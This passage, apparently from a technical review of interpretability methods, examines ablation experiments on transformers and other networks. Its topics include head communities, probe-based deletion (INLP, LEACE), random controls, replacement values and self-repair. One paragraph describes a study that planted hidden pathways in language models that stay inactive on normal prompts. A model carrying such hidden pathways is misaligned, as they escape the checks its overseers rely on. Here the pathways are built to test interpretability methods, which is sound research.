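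Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used only a model's weights to estimate how strongly each head's output aligns with what later heads read, then grouped strongly connected heads into communities. In GPT-2 small, one community of 30 heads contained the five heads that behaved most clearly like induction heads. To test this community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Because the model can predict the repeated tokens only by copying them, the drop in log loss from the first block to the second measures copying.

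Wang then mean-ablated the induction heads, the rest of the community, and the whole community in six models. The table shows the percentage of the copying gain that each ablation destroyed and the interaction calculated from those percentages.

| Model | Induction heads in the community | Rest of the community | Whole community | Interaction | Random heads outside the community, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
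| GPT-2 small | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | −39.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | +13.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.0 | 102.0 | 108.5 | +5.5 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | −62.9 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160m | 18.5 | 92.1 | 86.2 | −24.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 35.7 | 96.9 | 97.1 | −35.5 | 2.9 |

The community held all five top induction heads in three of the models, four each in GPT-2 large and Pythia-2.8B, and three in Pythia-160m. Ablating all five, including those outside the community, destroyed 3.6% of the gain in GPT-2 large, 41.3% in Pythia-2.8B and 60.0% in Pythia-160m. Values above 100% mean that the repeated block became harder to predict than the original. The GPT-Neo result is weak evidence about the community, because ablating random heads also destroyed most of that model's copying. Wang treats the result as a caveat rather than as evidence.

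Wang reports that ablating the whole community in GPT-2 small does far more damage than the total from ablating each part separately, and takes this as a sign of redundancy. The table shows a strongly negative interaction for the same model because it divides the community differently. Wang also split the 25 heads outside the induction group into a single head that records the previous token, which accounted for 1.9% of the gain, and the other 24, which accounted for 13.5%. With the induction heads' 60.8%, the three parts add up to 76.2%, which is 18.5 points less than the whole community's 94.7%.

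That figure combines two interactions of opposite sign. In Wang's separate results, the drops from ablating the previous-token head and the other 24 heads add up to 15.4%, but ablating them together causes a drop of 72.9%, an interaction of +57.5 points. The interaction between those 25 heads and the five induction heads is −39.0 points.

A plausible explanation is that several heads can supply the record of previous tokens, so losing one does little harm, while the induction heads cannot copy without that record and the record is of little use without them. The same community would then be redundant within one step, but the steps would depend on each other (an AND arrangement). Log loss may have inflated the +57.5, since additive contributions also produce positive interactions on that scale. That effect cannot explain the −39.0, so the evidence for dependence between the steps is stronger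 than the evidence for redundancy within one. The 13.5% for the 24 heads is also uncertain, because one of Wang's five random comparison sets destroyed 36.1%.

The results also show why networks are difficult to compare. Ablating five induction heads destroyed 60.8% of copying in GPT-2 small and only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium. The larger model may have more redundancy, or it may simply spread the work over more heads, since five heads are 3.5% of the heads in the small model and 1.3% in the medium one. The joint ablation gives some support to redundancy, because removing the same five heads from GPT-2 medium reduces copying by 18.0 points once the rest of the community is gone. But the interaction of +13.3 in GPT-2 medium is small enough that log loss alone might account for it.

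### Ablate and rescue

In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) applied the restoration test to a 781-million-parameter transformer with four parallel residual streams instead of one. Each layer reads a weighted combination of the streams and writes its output back to all four. The test comes from genetics, where researchers disable a gene and then check whether putting it back, or adding a substitute, restores the lost function.

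At each layer, Peng and colleagues set two streams to zero and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's output. They then restored one of the two, keeping the weights that mix the streams fixed at their original values, and calculated:

Recovery = 1 − (KL with one stream restored) / (KL with both ablated)

For streams 0 and 2, restoring stream 0 reversed 80.6% of the damage on average, and restoring stream 2 reversed 74.8%. Peng and colleagues interpret this as functional redundancy. Streams 1 and 3 had fairly similar activity but were less evenly matched. Restoring stream 3 reversed 82.4% of the damage, and restoring stream 1 reversed 66.6%. No pair behaved like an AND arrangement, in which each stream is useless without the other.

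Restoring stream 0 after ablating streams 0 and 2 leaves only stream 2 ablated, so the test contains the same information as two single ablations and a joint one. As a share of the joint damage, the interaction is the sum of the two recoveries minus 1, which is 0.55 for streams 0 and 2 and 0.49 for streams 1 and 3. The interaction is positive for all six pairs, ranging from 0.38 to 0.55.

These values are less impressive than they seem, because KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits when that change is small. Suppose that two streams contribute equally and push the logits in the same direction. If ablating one gives a KL divergence of 1 unit, ablating both gives 4, so restoring either one undoes 75% of the damage even without any redundancy.

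Unequal contributions can explain the asymmetry too. If one stream supplies 42% of the combined effect and the other 58%, restoring the smaller one leaves 0.58² = 34% of the damage, a recovery of 66%. Restoring the larger one leaves 0.42² = 18%, a recovery of 82%. These figures nearly match the results for streams 1 and 3. Restoring streams 0 and 2 recovers slightly more than additive contributions would predict. If restoring stream 0 recovers 80.6%, restoring stream 2 should recover about 69%, but Peng and colleagues found six points more.

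The quadratic rule may not hold well here, since zeroing two of four streams can change the output greatly. But the calculation shows that high recovery from either stream is not enough to establish redundancy. The test would be more informative if it measured damage in logits.

### Null results in a single-cell model

The case is harder when no ablation does much damage. Kendiukhov tested Geneformer, a transformer with 18 layers of 18 attention heads, trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. Biologists hope that its attention patterns reveal which genes regulate one another. Kendiukhov checked this against experiments that had suppressed individual genes in a line of human leukaemia cells. He used the attention between the suppressed gene and every other gene to predict which genes' activity would change.

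The measure was AUROC, the probability that a gene that did change receives a higher score than one that did not, so guessing gives 0.5. The intact model scored 0.704. Kendiukhov ranked all 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links, and then ablated the best ones:

| Ablation | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 regulatory heads | 0.704 |
| Top 20 regulatory heads | 0.703 |
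| Top 50 regulatory heads | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| All 18 heads in layer 14 | 0.704 |
| Feed-forward layers 13 to 15 | 0.704 |

None of the drops from removing regulatory heads was statistically significant, but the drop from removing 20 random heads was. Kendiukhov describes the overall pattern as "distributed redundancy".

If many heads can do the same work, ablating a few should cause little damage, but ablating enough of them together should cause a large loss. Ablating 50 random heads, 15% of the total, hardly changed the score. The damage also did not grow steadily with the number of heads removed: it was 0.003 for 10 heads, 0.007 for 20 and 0.0002 for 50. These results show no positive interaction that would support redundancy, and they are equally consistent with the heads contributing nothing to this prediction.

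Some of the results may also have been inevitable. The baseline of 0.704 is the score Kendiukhov reports for the attention in layer 13. If the ablation test took its predictions from that layer, removing the heads in layer 14 could not affect them, because a later layer cannot change an earlier one. The same applies to feed-forward layers 13 to 15, since the one in layer 13 comes after that layer's attention. All these ablations left the score exactly unchanged, whereas ablating feed-forward layer 8 lowered it by 0.005.

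Kendiukhov checked that the ablations altered the model's internal activity, and found that ablating regulatory heads changed the final output 23 times as much as ablating the same number of random heads, so the ablation had an effect. A large change in the output with no change in the score suggests that the heads matter for something the score does not measure.

It is also doubtful that there was a function to lose. The variance of a gene's activity, which can be calculated without a model, predicted the affected genes with an AUROC of 0.881. Adding the attention scores to simple statistics like this did not improve the predictions. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study had no decisive positive control, meaning a realistic case with known regulatory links that the method could recover. Without one, a null result could be due to the test rather than the model.

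### Too many combinations

There are far too many combinations of components to ablate each one in search of redundancy. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples, and 2^144 (about 2 × 10^43) possible sets in total.

Testing only pairs is feasible for a small model but can miss redundancy. If any one of three components is enough for a task, removing any two does no damage, and all the pairwise interactions are 0. Only removing all three reveals the redundancy.

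Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise. The experimenter ablates the most damaging component, then repeatedly adds to the ablated set whichever component most increases the joint damage. This works poorly for the OR arrangement, because no single removal does any damage, so nothing guides the first step. Starting with everything ablated and restoring components one at a time works poorly for an AND arrangement, because no single restoration helps. Mueller also recommends combining ablations with the reverse intervention, artificially activating a component when it would normally be inactive.

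An experimenter can also sample, removing the components one by one in a random order and recording how much damage each removal adds. Averaging the damage a component adds over many orders gives an estimate of its Shapley value. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, 1,000 random orders would take about 144,000 tests. If each removal adds between 0 and 1 unit of damage, the standard error of each estimate is at most 0.016. In a simulation, Kendiukhov found that Shapley estimates had a correlation of 0.79 with the true ranking of interactions, compared with 0.41 for single-component estimates, though the simulated data followed the assumptions behind the method.

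The damage from each individual removal can distinguish redundancy from the other arrangements, but the average cannot. Suppose again that three components account for a task. If any one of them is enough, removing a component has no effect when it goes first or second and eliminates all performance when it goes last. If the task needs all three, removing the first component eliminates all performance, and removing the others has no further effect. If they contribute equally and additively, each removal reduces performance by a third of the original level. Each component's Shapley value is one third in all three cases, so the experimenter has to compare the damage from early and late removals.

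This comparison is most useful within a small group of candidates, such as one of Wang's communities. When all 144 heads are removed in random order, most are removed after dozens of others, when the network may no longer be able to do the task.

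## Checking that the ablation removed its target

Every test so far depends on the ablation removing its intended target and doing no other harm. But an ablation may remove too little, because the same information survives elsewhere in the layer, or cause unintended damage, because later layers receive activations that never occurred in training.

### Information that survives in the same layer

The first failure is easiest to see when the component is a direction in the space of activations. Researchers find such directions with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a variable from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. The weights, scaled to length 1, form a direction ŵ. To ablate it, the experimenter subtracts the part of the activation vector h that lies along it:

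h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

A large loss of accuracy after an ablation usually counts as evidence that the network needs the variable, and a loss near zero as evidence that it does not. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because the ablation often fails to remove the variable.

Suppose a layer stores a binary variable y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first coordinate. The ablation leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new probe trained on the ablated activations reads y perfectly from the second coordinate. The effect on the network depends on what its later layers read:

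| Later layers read | Damage without the first coordinate | Damage without the second | Damage without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the second | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either one | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the last row is a case of redundancy. In the other two, one coordinate is a duplicate that the network does not use. Jiang's *refit check*, which trains a new probe after the ablation, succeeds in all three cases once the first coordinate is gone. This shows that y has survived, but not whether the network can use what is left.

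Jiang trained five kinds of small four-layer networks on three tasks. The networks were transformers, two versions of Mamba (an architecture that updates a fixed-size internal state at each token instead of attending to earlier tokens), and two older recurrent designs, LSTMs and GRUs. In the parity task, the network tracks whether the bits so far contain an odd number of 1s. In the permutation task, it tracks the combined effect of a series of reorderings of three objects. In the bracket task, it tracks how deeply the current position is nested, from 0 to 10. Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained language models, the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on these tasks.

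After one direction was removed, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of the 60 small networks. The networks' own accuracy fell by close to a third on the bracket task and by at most 4.9% on the other two tasks. The usual reading would be that the networks depend on nesting depth but not on parity, although both variables were still readable.

A direction can also be a poor target because the activations hardly vary along it. Researchers often rescale each coordinate to the same variance before training a probe, then convert the weights back. The conversion divides each weight by the coordinate's standard deviation, which gives large weights to coordinates that vary little. In the pretrained Mamba, deleting the probe's direction for parity reduced accuracy by 0.02%, but the activations varied no more along that direction than along a random one, so the result isn't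 evidence for or against Mamba needing parity.

### Iterative nullspace projection

A more thorough method is *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the variable.
2. Delete the direction it uses, or all its directions if the variable has more than two values.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and delete its directions too.
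4. Repeat until no new probe beats chance.

The experimenter then deletes all the collected directions from the running network. If h = (y, y), the first round removes the first coordinate and the second removes the other.

Jiang applied INLP to the pretrained models, removing at most 256 of the 768 directions. Losses in the table are relative, so 0 means no loss and 1 means a fall to chance.

| Model and task | Loss from one direction, worst layer | Loss from INLP | Loss from as many random directions | Probe accuracy before and after INLP |
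|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, parity | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.98, 0.54 |
| Mamba, parity | under 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.98, 0.64 |
| Pythia, brackets | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.99, 0.42 |
| Mamba, brackets | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.99, 0.49 |

On parity, models that seemed unaffected by losing the variable depend heavily on the directions that carry it. The bracket results are weaker, especially for Pythia, because deleting a third of the layer at random is already destructive. The small networks had the same problem. Deleting 100 of a transformer's 128 dimensions at random reduced performance on the bracket task by 0.59, so Jiang compares the deletions at 32 directions instead, where INLP reduced it by 0.83 and random deletion by 0.04.

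Even INLP did not remove everything. Only 4 of the 16 runs on pretrained models brought the probe's accuracy down to chance before reaching the limit. The results also varied widely between the four runs of each model, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

INLP also removes only information that a linear probe can detect. When Ravfogel and colleagues used it to remove gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. In one of Jiang's small Mamba networks, removing 23 directions with INLP reduced the parity probe to chance, yet the network lost no accuracy. Parity may have survived in a nonlinear form that the rest of the network could use.

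### The number of directions is not the number of copies

INLP can need several directions to remove a variable that a layer stores only once, so the number of directions it needs is not a reliable measure of redundancy. Jiang treats it as one when concluding that the wider pretrained models hold the target "far more redundantly" than the small ones.

Suppose a layer's activation is h = (y + n, n), where y is 1 or −1 and n is unrelated noise of 0.3 or −0.3. A probe can recover y exactly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. Deleting that direction leaves y/2 + n in both coordinates. This is 0.2 or 0.8 when y is 1, and −0.2 or −0.8 when y is −1, so a new probe can still read y from the sign. INLP therefore has to delete a second direction, which sets the whole layer to zero. Deleting only the first coordinate would have left (0, n), which removes y and keeps n.

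The better choice of direction follows from a theorem in *LEACE* (2023). Under standard training objectives, linear probes do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. Deleting the differences between the class averages is therefore enough. The paper's method, also called LEACE, does this with the smallest possible change to the activations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a variable with two values, the method needs to remove at most one direction. Removing a single direction would therefore have defeated Jiang's parity probes if that direction had been the difference between the two class averages instead of the probe's own weights.

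The choice of method can also change where a function seems to be located. INLP deleted 360 dimensions to remove part-of-speech information from BERT, while LEACE deleted 17. The damage peaked at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. *LEACE* attributes the difference to the hundreds of extra dimensions that INLP deleted, which may hold much information besides parts of speech.

### Controls for the size of the deletion

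Because any large deletion harms performance, researchers compare the targeted deletion with random ones. A *dimension-matched control* removes as many directions as the targeted deletion, but chooses them at random. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this control in *Amnesic Probing* to test which grammatical information BERT needs to predict words.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of this work and compared INLP with *mean projection*, which deletes one direction per class, based on the class averages. The intact model predicted 94.1% of words correctly. The table shows its accuracy after each deletion, with the number of directions deleted in brackets.

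| Information removed | INLP | Random | Mean projection | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% (779) | 4.7% (779) | 79.5% (41) | 94.0% (41) |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% (765) | 4.9% (765) | 65.4% (45) | 93.9% (45) |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% (240) | 90.2% (240) | 86.9% (12) | 94.1% (12) |

In the first two rows, INLP does enormous damage but less than random deletion, so it provides no evidence that BERT uses the information. Deleting so many of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves almost nothing. Mean projection does far less damage than INLP but passes the random-deletion control in every row.

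A second control is to restore the target information and see whether accuracy recovers, as it should if the ablation removed nothing else. Elazar and colleagues did this by supplying the correct labels alongside the ablated activations and retraining the output layer. For grammatical relations, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that accuracy recovered to 96.8% after mean projection but only 87.1% after INLP, so INLP had removed other useful information too. Retraining can itself raise accuracy by a few points, which is why 96.8% exceeds the original 94.1%.

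Deleting an equal number of random directions is a weak control when that number is small. A random subspace of k dimensions in a stream of d dimensions contains on average a fraction k/d of the activations' squared length. For 10 dimensions out of 5,120, that is about 0.2%. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a study of 29 models, deleting a concept's direction removed 66.3% of the separation between examples with and without the concept, while deleting a random direction removed 0.07%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges that beating such a control in its own experiment may show only that the network uses the chosen directions for something.

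A stricter *variance-matched control* deletes random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the target. For each probe direction, Jiang drew 10,000 random candidates and kept the 200 closest in variance. Deleting these caused an average relative loss of at most 0.004, so the amount of variance removed does not explain the damage from deleting the probe directions. The size of that damage is less clear, since Jiang gives parity losses of 19% and 32% in this comparison but at most 4.9% elsewhere. Jiang also used this control only for single directions. The random subspaces in the INLP tests matched the number of dimensions but not the variance, so it is unclear how much of the 0.71 and 0.89 comes from deleting unusually active directions.

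Each control needs more than one random draw. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept only a few random dimensions of a language model's activations and found that as few as three could preserve full performance or lose much of it, depending on which were drawn.

### Damage from the replacement value

An ablation can also do damage beyond removing its target, because it has to put something in place of the output it removes. Li and Janson distinguish *deletion*, the loss of the information the component carried, from *spoofing*, the harm done by the replacement. Spoofing can make later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or give them a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

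Suppose a component outputs 2 when a sentence's subject is singular and 0 when it is plural, and the two cases are equally common. The logit difference between "is" and "are" equals this output minus 1. The table shows the damage in KL divergence.

| Replacement | Singular sentences | Plural sentences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.46 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Output on a random sentence | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
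| Mean (1) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Zero ablation makes every sentence look plural, so it harms performance only on singular ones. This makes the component look like a module for singular subjects, although it serves both kinds equally. Resampling ablation gives the wrong signal half the time, and mean ablation signals neither singular nor plural.

Li and Janson call the use of their least damaging constant, a*, *optimal ablation*:

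a* = the value of a that minimises E[damage on input x when a replaces the output]

In the example, a* is also 1. In a real network, Li and Janson start from the mean and search for a* by gradient descent. No replacement chosen independently of the input does less damage on average than a*. Such a replacement is either a constant or a random mixture of constants, and a mixture's average damage cannot be lower than that of its best constant. All these replacements delete everything the component conveyed about the input, so any damage beyond the minimum comes from spoofing. Some spoofing may remain even at the minimum if every possible value conveys something to later layers.

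The choice of replacement value can change which components seem important. Li and Janson used several ablation methods to rank the components of GPT-2 small by how much ablating each one hurt performance on the Mary–John task, and compared each ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

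The choice of replacement value can also make a function seem more or less spread out. In GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson replaced the subject of factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restored the original outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at a time. When they used random noise as the replacement, the best group recovered 20.2% of the lost probability, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on average. With the optimal constant, the figures were 42.6% and 1.7%. The same network therefore looks more localised when the replacement itself does less damage.

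The same ablation method can disturb some networks more than others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation of the units most important for various grammatical rules. The damage from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in five language models, including Llama and Mistral, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations in the five models are almost exactly zero, so the two ablations are nearly the same, but GPT-2's averages are often far from zero. Zeroing units is therefore a more drastic intervention in GPT-2 than in Llama.

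Training can create a similar difference. *Dropout* sets random units to zero during training, so the network learns to treat zero as a missing signal. Li and Janson point out that dropout also encourages networks to spread the same computation over many components. If such a network withstands zero ablation better than another, the reason may be real redundancy, its training with zeroed units, or both. The same is true of networks trained with whole layers removed at random.

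### Activations outside the normal range

One possible safeguard is to check whether the altered activations resemble those the network produces on ordinary inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common interventions often fail this check. Even combining two normal activations can produce an abnormal one. For example, if normal activations fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

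An abnormal activation is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it triggers a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from normal activations can separate the two cases. In four language models, they planted hidden pathways that were inactive on the normal test prompts, then intervened to change the models' answers. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

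On a task with gendered pronouns, the distance to the nearest normal activation identified these interventions with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing. A better test kept later neurons within their normal ranges and measured how much of the answer disappeared. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal. These interventions were meant to produce a new answer, whereas an ablation is meant to destroy one, but in both cases an activation can look normal and still have an abnormal effect.

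Another approach is to compare the intervention with another that disturbs the network equally. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) replaced activations in the language model Gemma 3 at two neighbouring token positions. The replacements were as similar to the original activations at one position as at the other, but they restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence at one and none at the other, whereas general disruption would have affected both.

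### Reading and writing the same tensor

Comparing architectures carries a further risk, because software may return different quantities under similar names. A Mamba block returns two *tensors* (arrays of numbers), which are its own output and the residual stream before that output was added. The stream after the block is their sum, so an experimenter who saves only the second tensor is reading the stream one block too early. Jiang found that the resulting error is 0.31 of the true stream's size in the middle of the network and over 0.90 at either end. Pythia's software creates a different problem by returning the last layer's stream only after the final normalisation.

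If the probe reads one tensor and the ablation changes another, the deleted direction may not carry the variable. An earlier version of Jiang's analysis had this flaw, and pretrained Mamba seemed to have no layer sensitive to losing a single direction, which would have made it look more robust than the transformer Pythia. With the probe and the ablation on the same tensor, Mamba was, if anything, more fragile. Deleting a single direction at each model's most sensitive layer removed 46% of Mamba's accuracy on the bracket task and 30% of Pythia's.

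Choosing the layer with the best probe accuracy would have been similarly misleading, because the loss in that layer was 19% for Pythia and under 1% for Mamba.

### Effects on the choice between modularity and redundancy

Incomplete removal most often makes a network look redundant, because a function that survives may still be using the information the experimenter meant to delete. It can also produce false evidence of modularity. Suppose a network's representation is h = (y, y), where task 1 reads the first coordinate and task 2 reads the second. Deleting the first coordinate impairs only task 1, which suggests that task 2 does not need y. The tasks use separate coordinates, but both depend on y.

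Excessive damage can hide either modularity or redundancy. A replacement that disrupts many later computations will impair every task, so a specialised component looks like a general one. It can also mask a working backup if its signal for the wrong answer outweighs the backup's signal for the right one. And as the singular and plural sentences show, a replacement that matches one kind of input can cause a selective loss even when the component isn't specialised.

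The answer may also differ between kinds of component. In Jiang's small transformers, the four attention heads in the first layer attended to open brackets almost identically. Deleting 32 directions from that layer's output lowered relative accuracy by 0.83. Jiang concludes that the heads are redundant but the directions are not. The evidence about the heads is weaker, because Jiang inferred their redundancy only from their similar attention patterns and did not ablate them.

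Deleting the same number of directions from two networks can remove more of the target from one than from the other. INLP left the parity probe at 0.54 in Pythia and 0.64 in Mamba, against a chance level of 0.50, so it removed more of the target from Pythia. Mamba still lost more accuracy (0.89 against 0.71), but each network had only four runs and the results varied widely between runs, so the gap is not good evidence that Mamba depends more on parity. A fair comparison would ablate both networks until refitted probes fell to the same level, then compare each network's accuracy loss with the loss from random deletions of equal dimension and variance.

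## Self-repair after ablation

An ablation that removes exactly its target can still do little damage. Another component may already produce the same signal in the intact network and continue to do so, or a later component may change its output once the target is gone. If that change offsets part of the damage, it is called *self-repair*. Self-repair can look like redundancy even when the network has no second copy of the function, because a later component can offset damage by no longer counteracting the missing one.

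### Direct and total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measures self-repair as the gap between two quantities from causal inference. The *total effect* of an ablation is the change in the output when all later components recompute their outputs from the altered input, as in an ordinary ablation. The *direct effect* is the change in the output when every other component keeps its value from the intact run, so that only the ablated component's own contribution to the final sum is removed.

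Self-repair = total effect − direct effect

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The next table shows four toy networks that each favour the right answer by a logit difference of 6. In all four, component A adds 2 to that difference, so the direct effect of ablating it is −2. The networks differ in what a later component B does.

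| Role of B | B's contribution, before and after | Rest of the network | Logit difference without A | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate signal | 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Backup | 0, 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Counterweight | −1.5, 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Depends on A | 1, 0 | 3 | 3 | −1 |

The network with a duplicate signal is redundant but shows no self-repair. The backup and the counterweight produce the same self-repair, but only the backup can supply the signal that A supplied. In the last network, ablating A also makes B fail, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

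McGrath and colleagues describe the extreme versions of the two middle cases. If a later component cancels A's signal completely, the output is zero with or without A. If a perfect backup replaces the signal after ablation, the output stays at its original value. Ablating A has no total effect in either case, but in the first case A's signal never reached the output.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

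Wang and colleagues found self-repair while checking whether their circuit for the Mary–John task was complete. Three *name-mover heads* in the circuit attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Ablating all three together reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

They then looked for the heads that now had a direct effect on the answer. They used *path patching*, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, in this case the direct route to the logits. They selected the eight heads with the largest direct influence after the ablation and named them backup name movers. These heads were already active in the intact network. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended to both names equally and copied both, and two copied the wrong name.

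Tests of sufficiency can miss such backups. A circuit without the backup heads or the two heads that lower the right name's logit came within about 0.1 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. But when Wang and colleagues ablated whole classes of heads, the full model did much better than this circuit because it still had the backups.

Single ablations also miss backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 heads in GPT-2 small other than the name movers by the damage from ablating each alone, which identified the eight backups with an AUROC of only 0.60. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were ablated raised the AUROC to 0.94.

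Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout during training might be the cause, but left open whether the same thing happened in other models.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter language model that had the same design as Google DeepMind's Chinchilla and was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking for Honus Wagner's sport, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on 15 other prompts. They then compared each later layer's direct effect on the model's top answer before and after the ablation.

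In McGrath and colleagues' examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more, while most others hardly changed. They named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The effect shows that self-repair does not require dropout, though dropout may still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2.

The feed-forward layers responded differently. Late feed-forward layers often lowered the logit of the model's top answer, an effect McGrath and colleagues call *erasure*, and they lowered it less after the ablation of an attention layer that had raised it. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

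The relationship was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation. But almost all the compensation for that layer came from reduced erasure in the feed-forward layers, and hardly any from other attention layers. The most regular part of the response therefore does not require a second source of the answer.

### Normalisation and erasure neurons

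Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary text by ablating individual heads rather than whole layers. They tested several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, on up to a million tokens per model. To focus on each head's role, they averaged over the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the loss, so ablating a helpful head raised the logit of the correct token. Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms that contribute to self-repair and concluded that it was unlikely to have a single explanation.

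The first is the normalisation step before the final logits. If an ablation shrinks the residual stream, this step amplifies everything that remains. Let R be the size of the stream before the ablation divided by its size afterwards. If no other component responds, the change in the right token's logit is:

Change = (R − 1) × original logit + R × direct effect

For example, a head might add 0.5 to a logit of 15, and ablating it might shrink the stream by about 2%, so that R = 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so normalisation offsets 0.29 of the lost 0.5.

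An attention head that favours the right token usually writes in a similar direction to other components, so removing its output tends to shrink the residual stream. For one head in Pythia-160m, R was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. The amount of apparent self-repair therefore depends partly on the value that replaces the head's output.

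Repair through normalisation is not redundancy, because normalisation scales all the remaining contributions by the same factor. It can widen an existing lead, but it cannot restore the right answer's lead once a wrong answer scores higher.

The size of normalisation's contribution to self-repair is uncertain. Rushing and Nanda calculated that normalisation made up around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, after limiting the value for each token to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity, and they advise treating the figure as rough.

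The second mechanism is erasure by individual neurons. In Rushing and Nanda's example, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by adding −0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Ablating the early component also removes the later one's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

A few neurons can do much of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron with the strongest response, out of 11,008 in the layer, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect on over 40% of the selected tokens. Different neurons responded on different prompts. Picking the strongest neurons after measuring their responses exaggerates their share, because many others change slightly in both directions and partly cancel out.

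Rushing and Nanda also propose an explanation for genuine backups, the *iterative inference hypothesis*. On this view, each layer reduces the remaining error in the current prediction. Several heads may be able to copy a name, but once an early head has done so, later heads have no error to correct. If the early head is ablated, the error remains and a later head corrects it.

In support of this hypothesis, they report that GPT-2's backup heads started copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The backups evidently can copy names and lack only the right input. However, Rushing and Nanda noticed no self-repair for induction heads or previous-token heads, so the hypothesis does not seem to cover every function.

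### Ablation as a dose

These studies mostly compared a network with and without a component. Comparing only these two conditions cannot show whether a later component switches on after the loss or responds gradually to any change in the signal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) varies the signal in steps and argues that self-repair is mostly a gradual response already active in the intact network.

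They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether simple factual statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they found a *core* of one or two neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct answer, measured in logits.

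Ahmad and colleagues express any value v put into a core neuron as a *dose*:

Dose = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on a statement and on its partner, and Δ is the partner's activation minus the statement's own. A neuron might have an activation of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so that m = 3. Different replacement values then give these doses:

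| Value put in | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| The statement's own activation | +1 | +1 |
| The midpoint, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The partner's activation | −1 | −1 |
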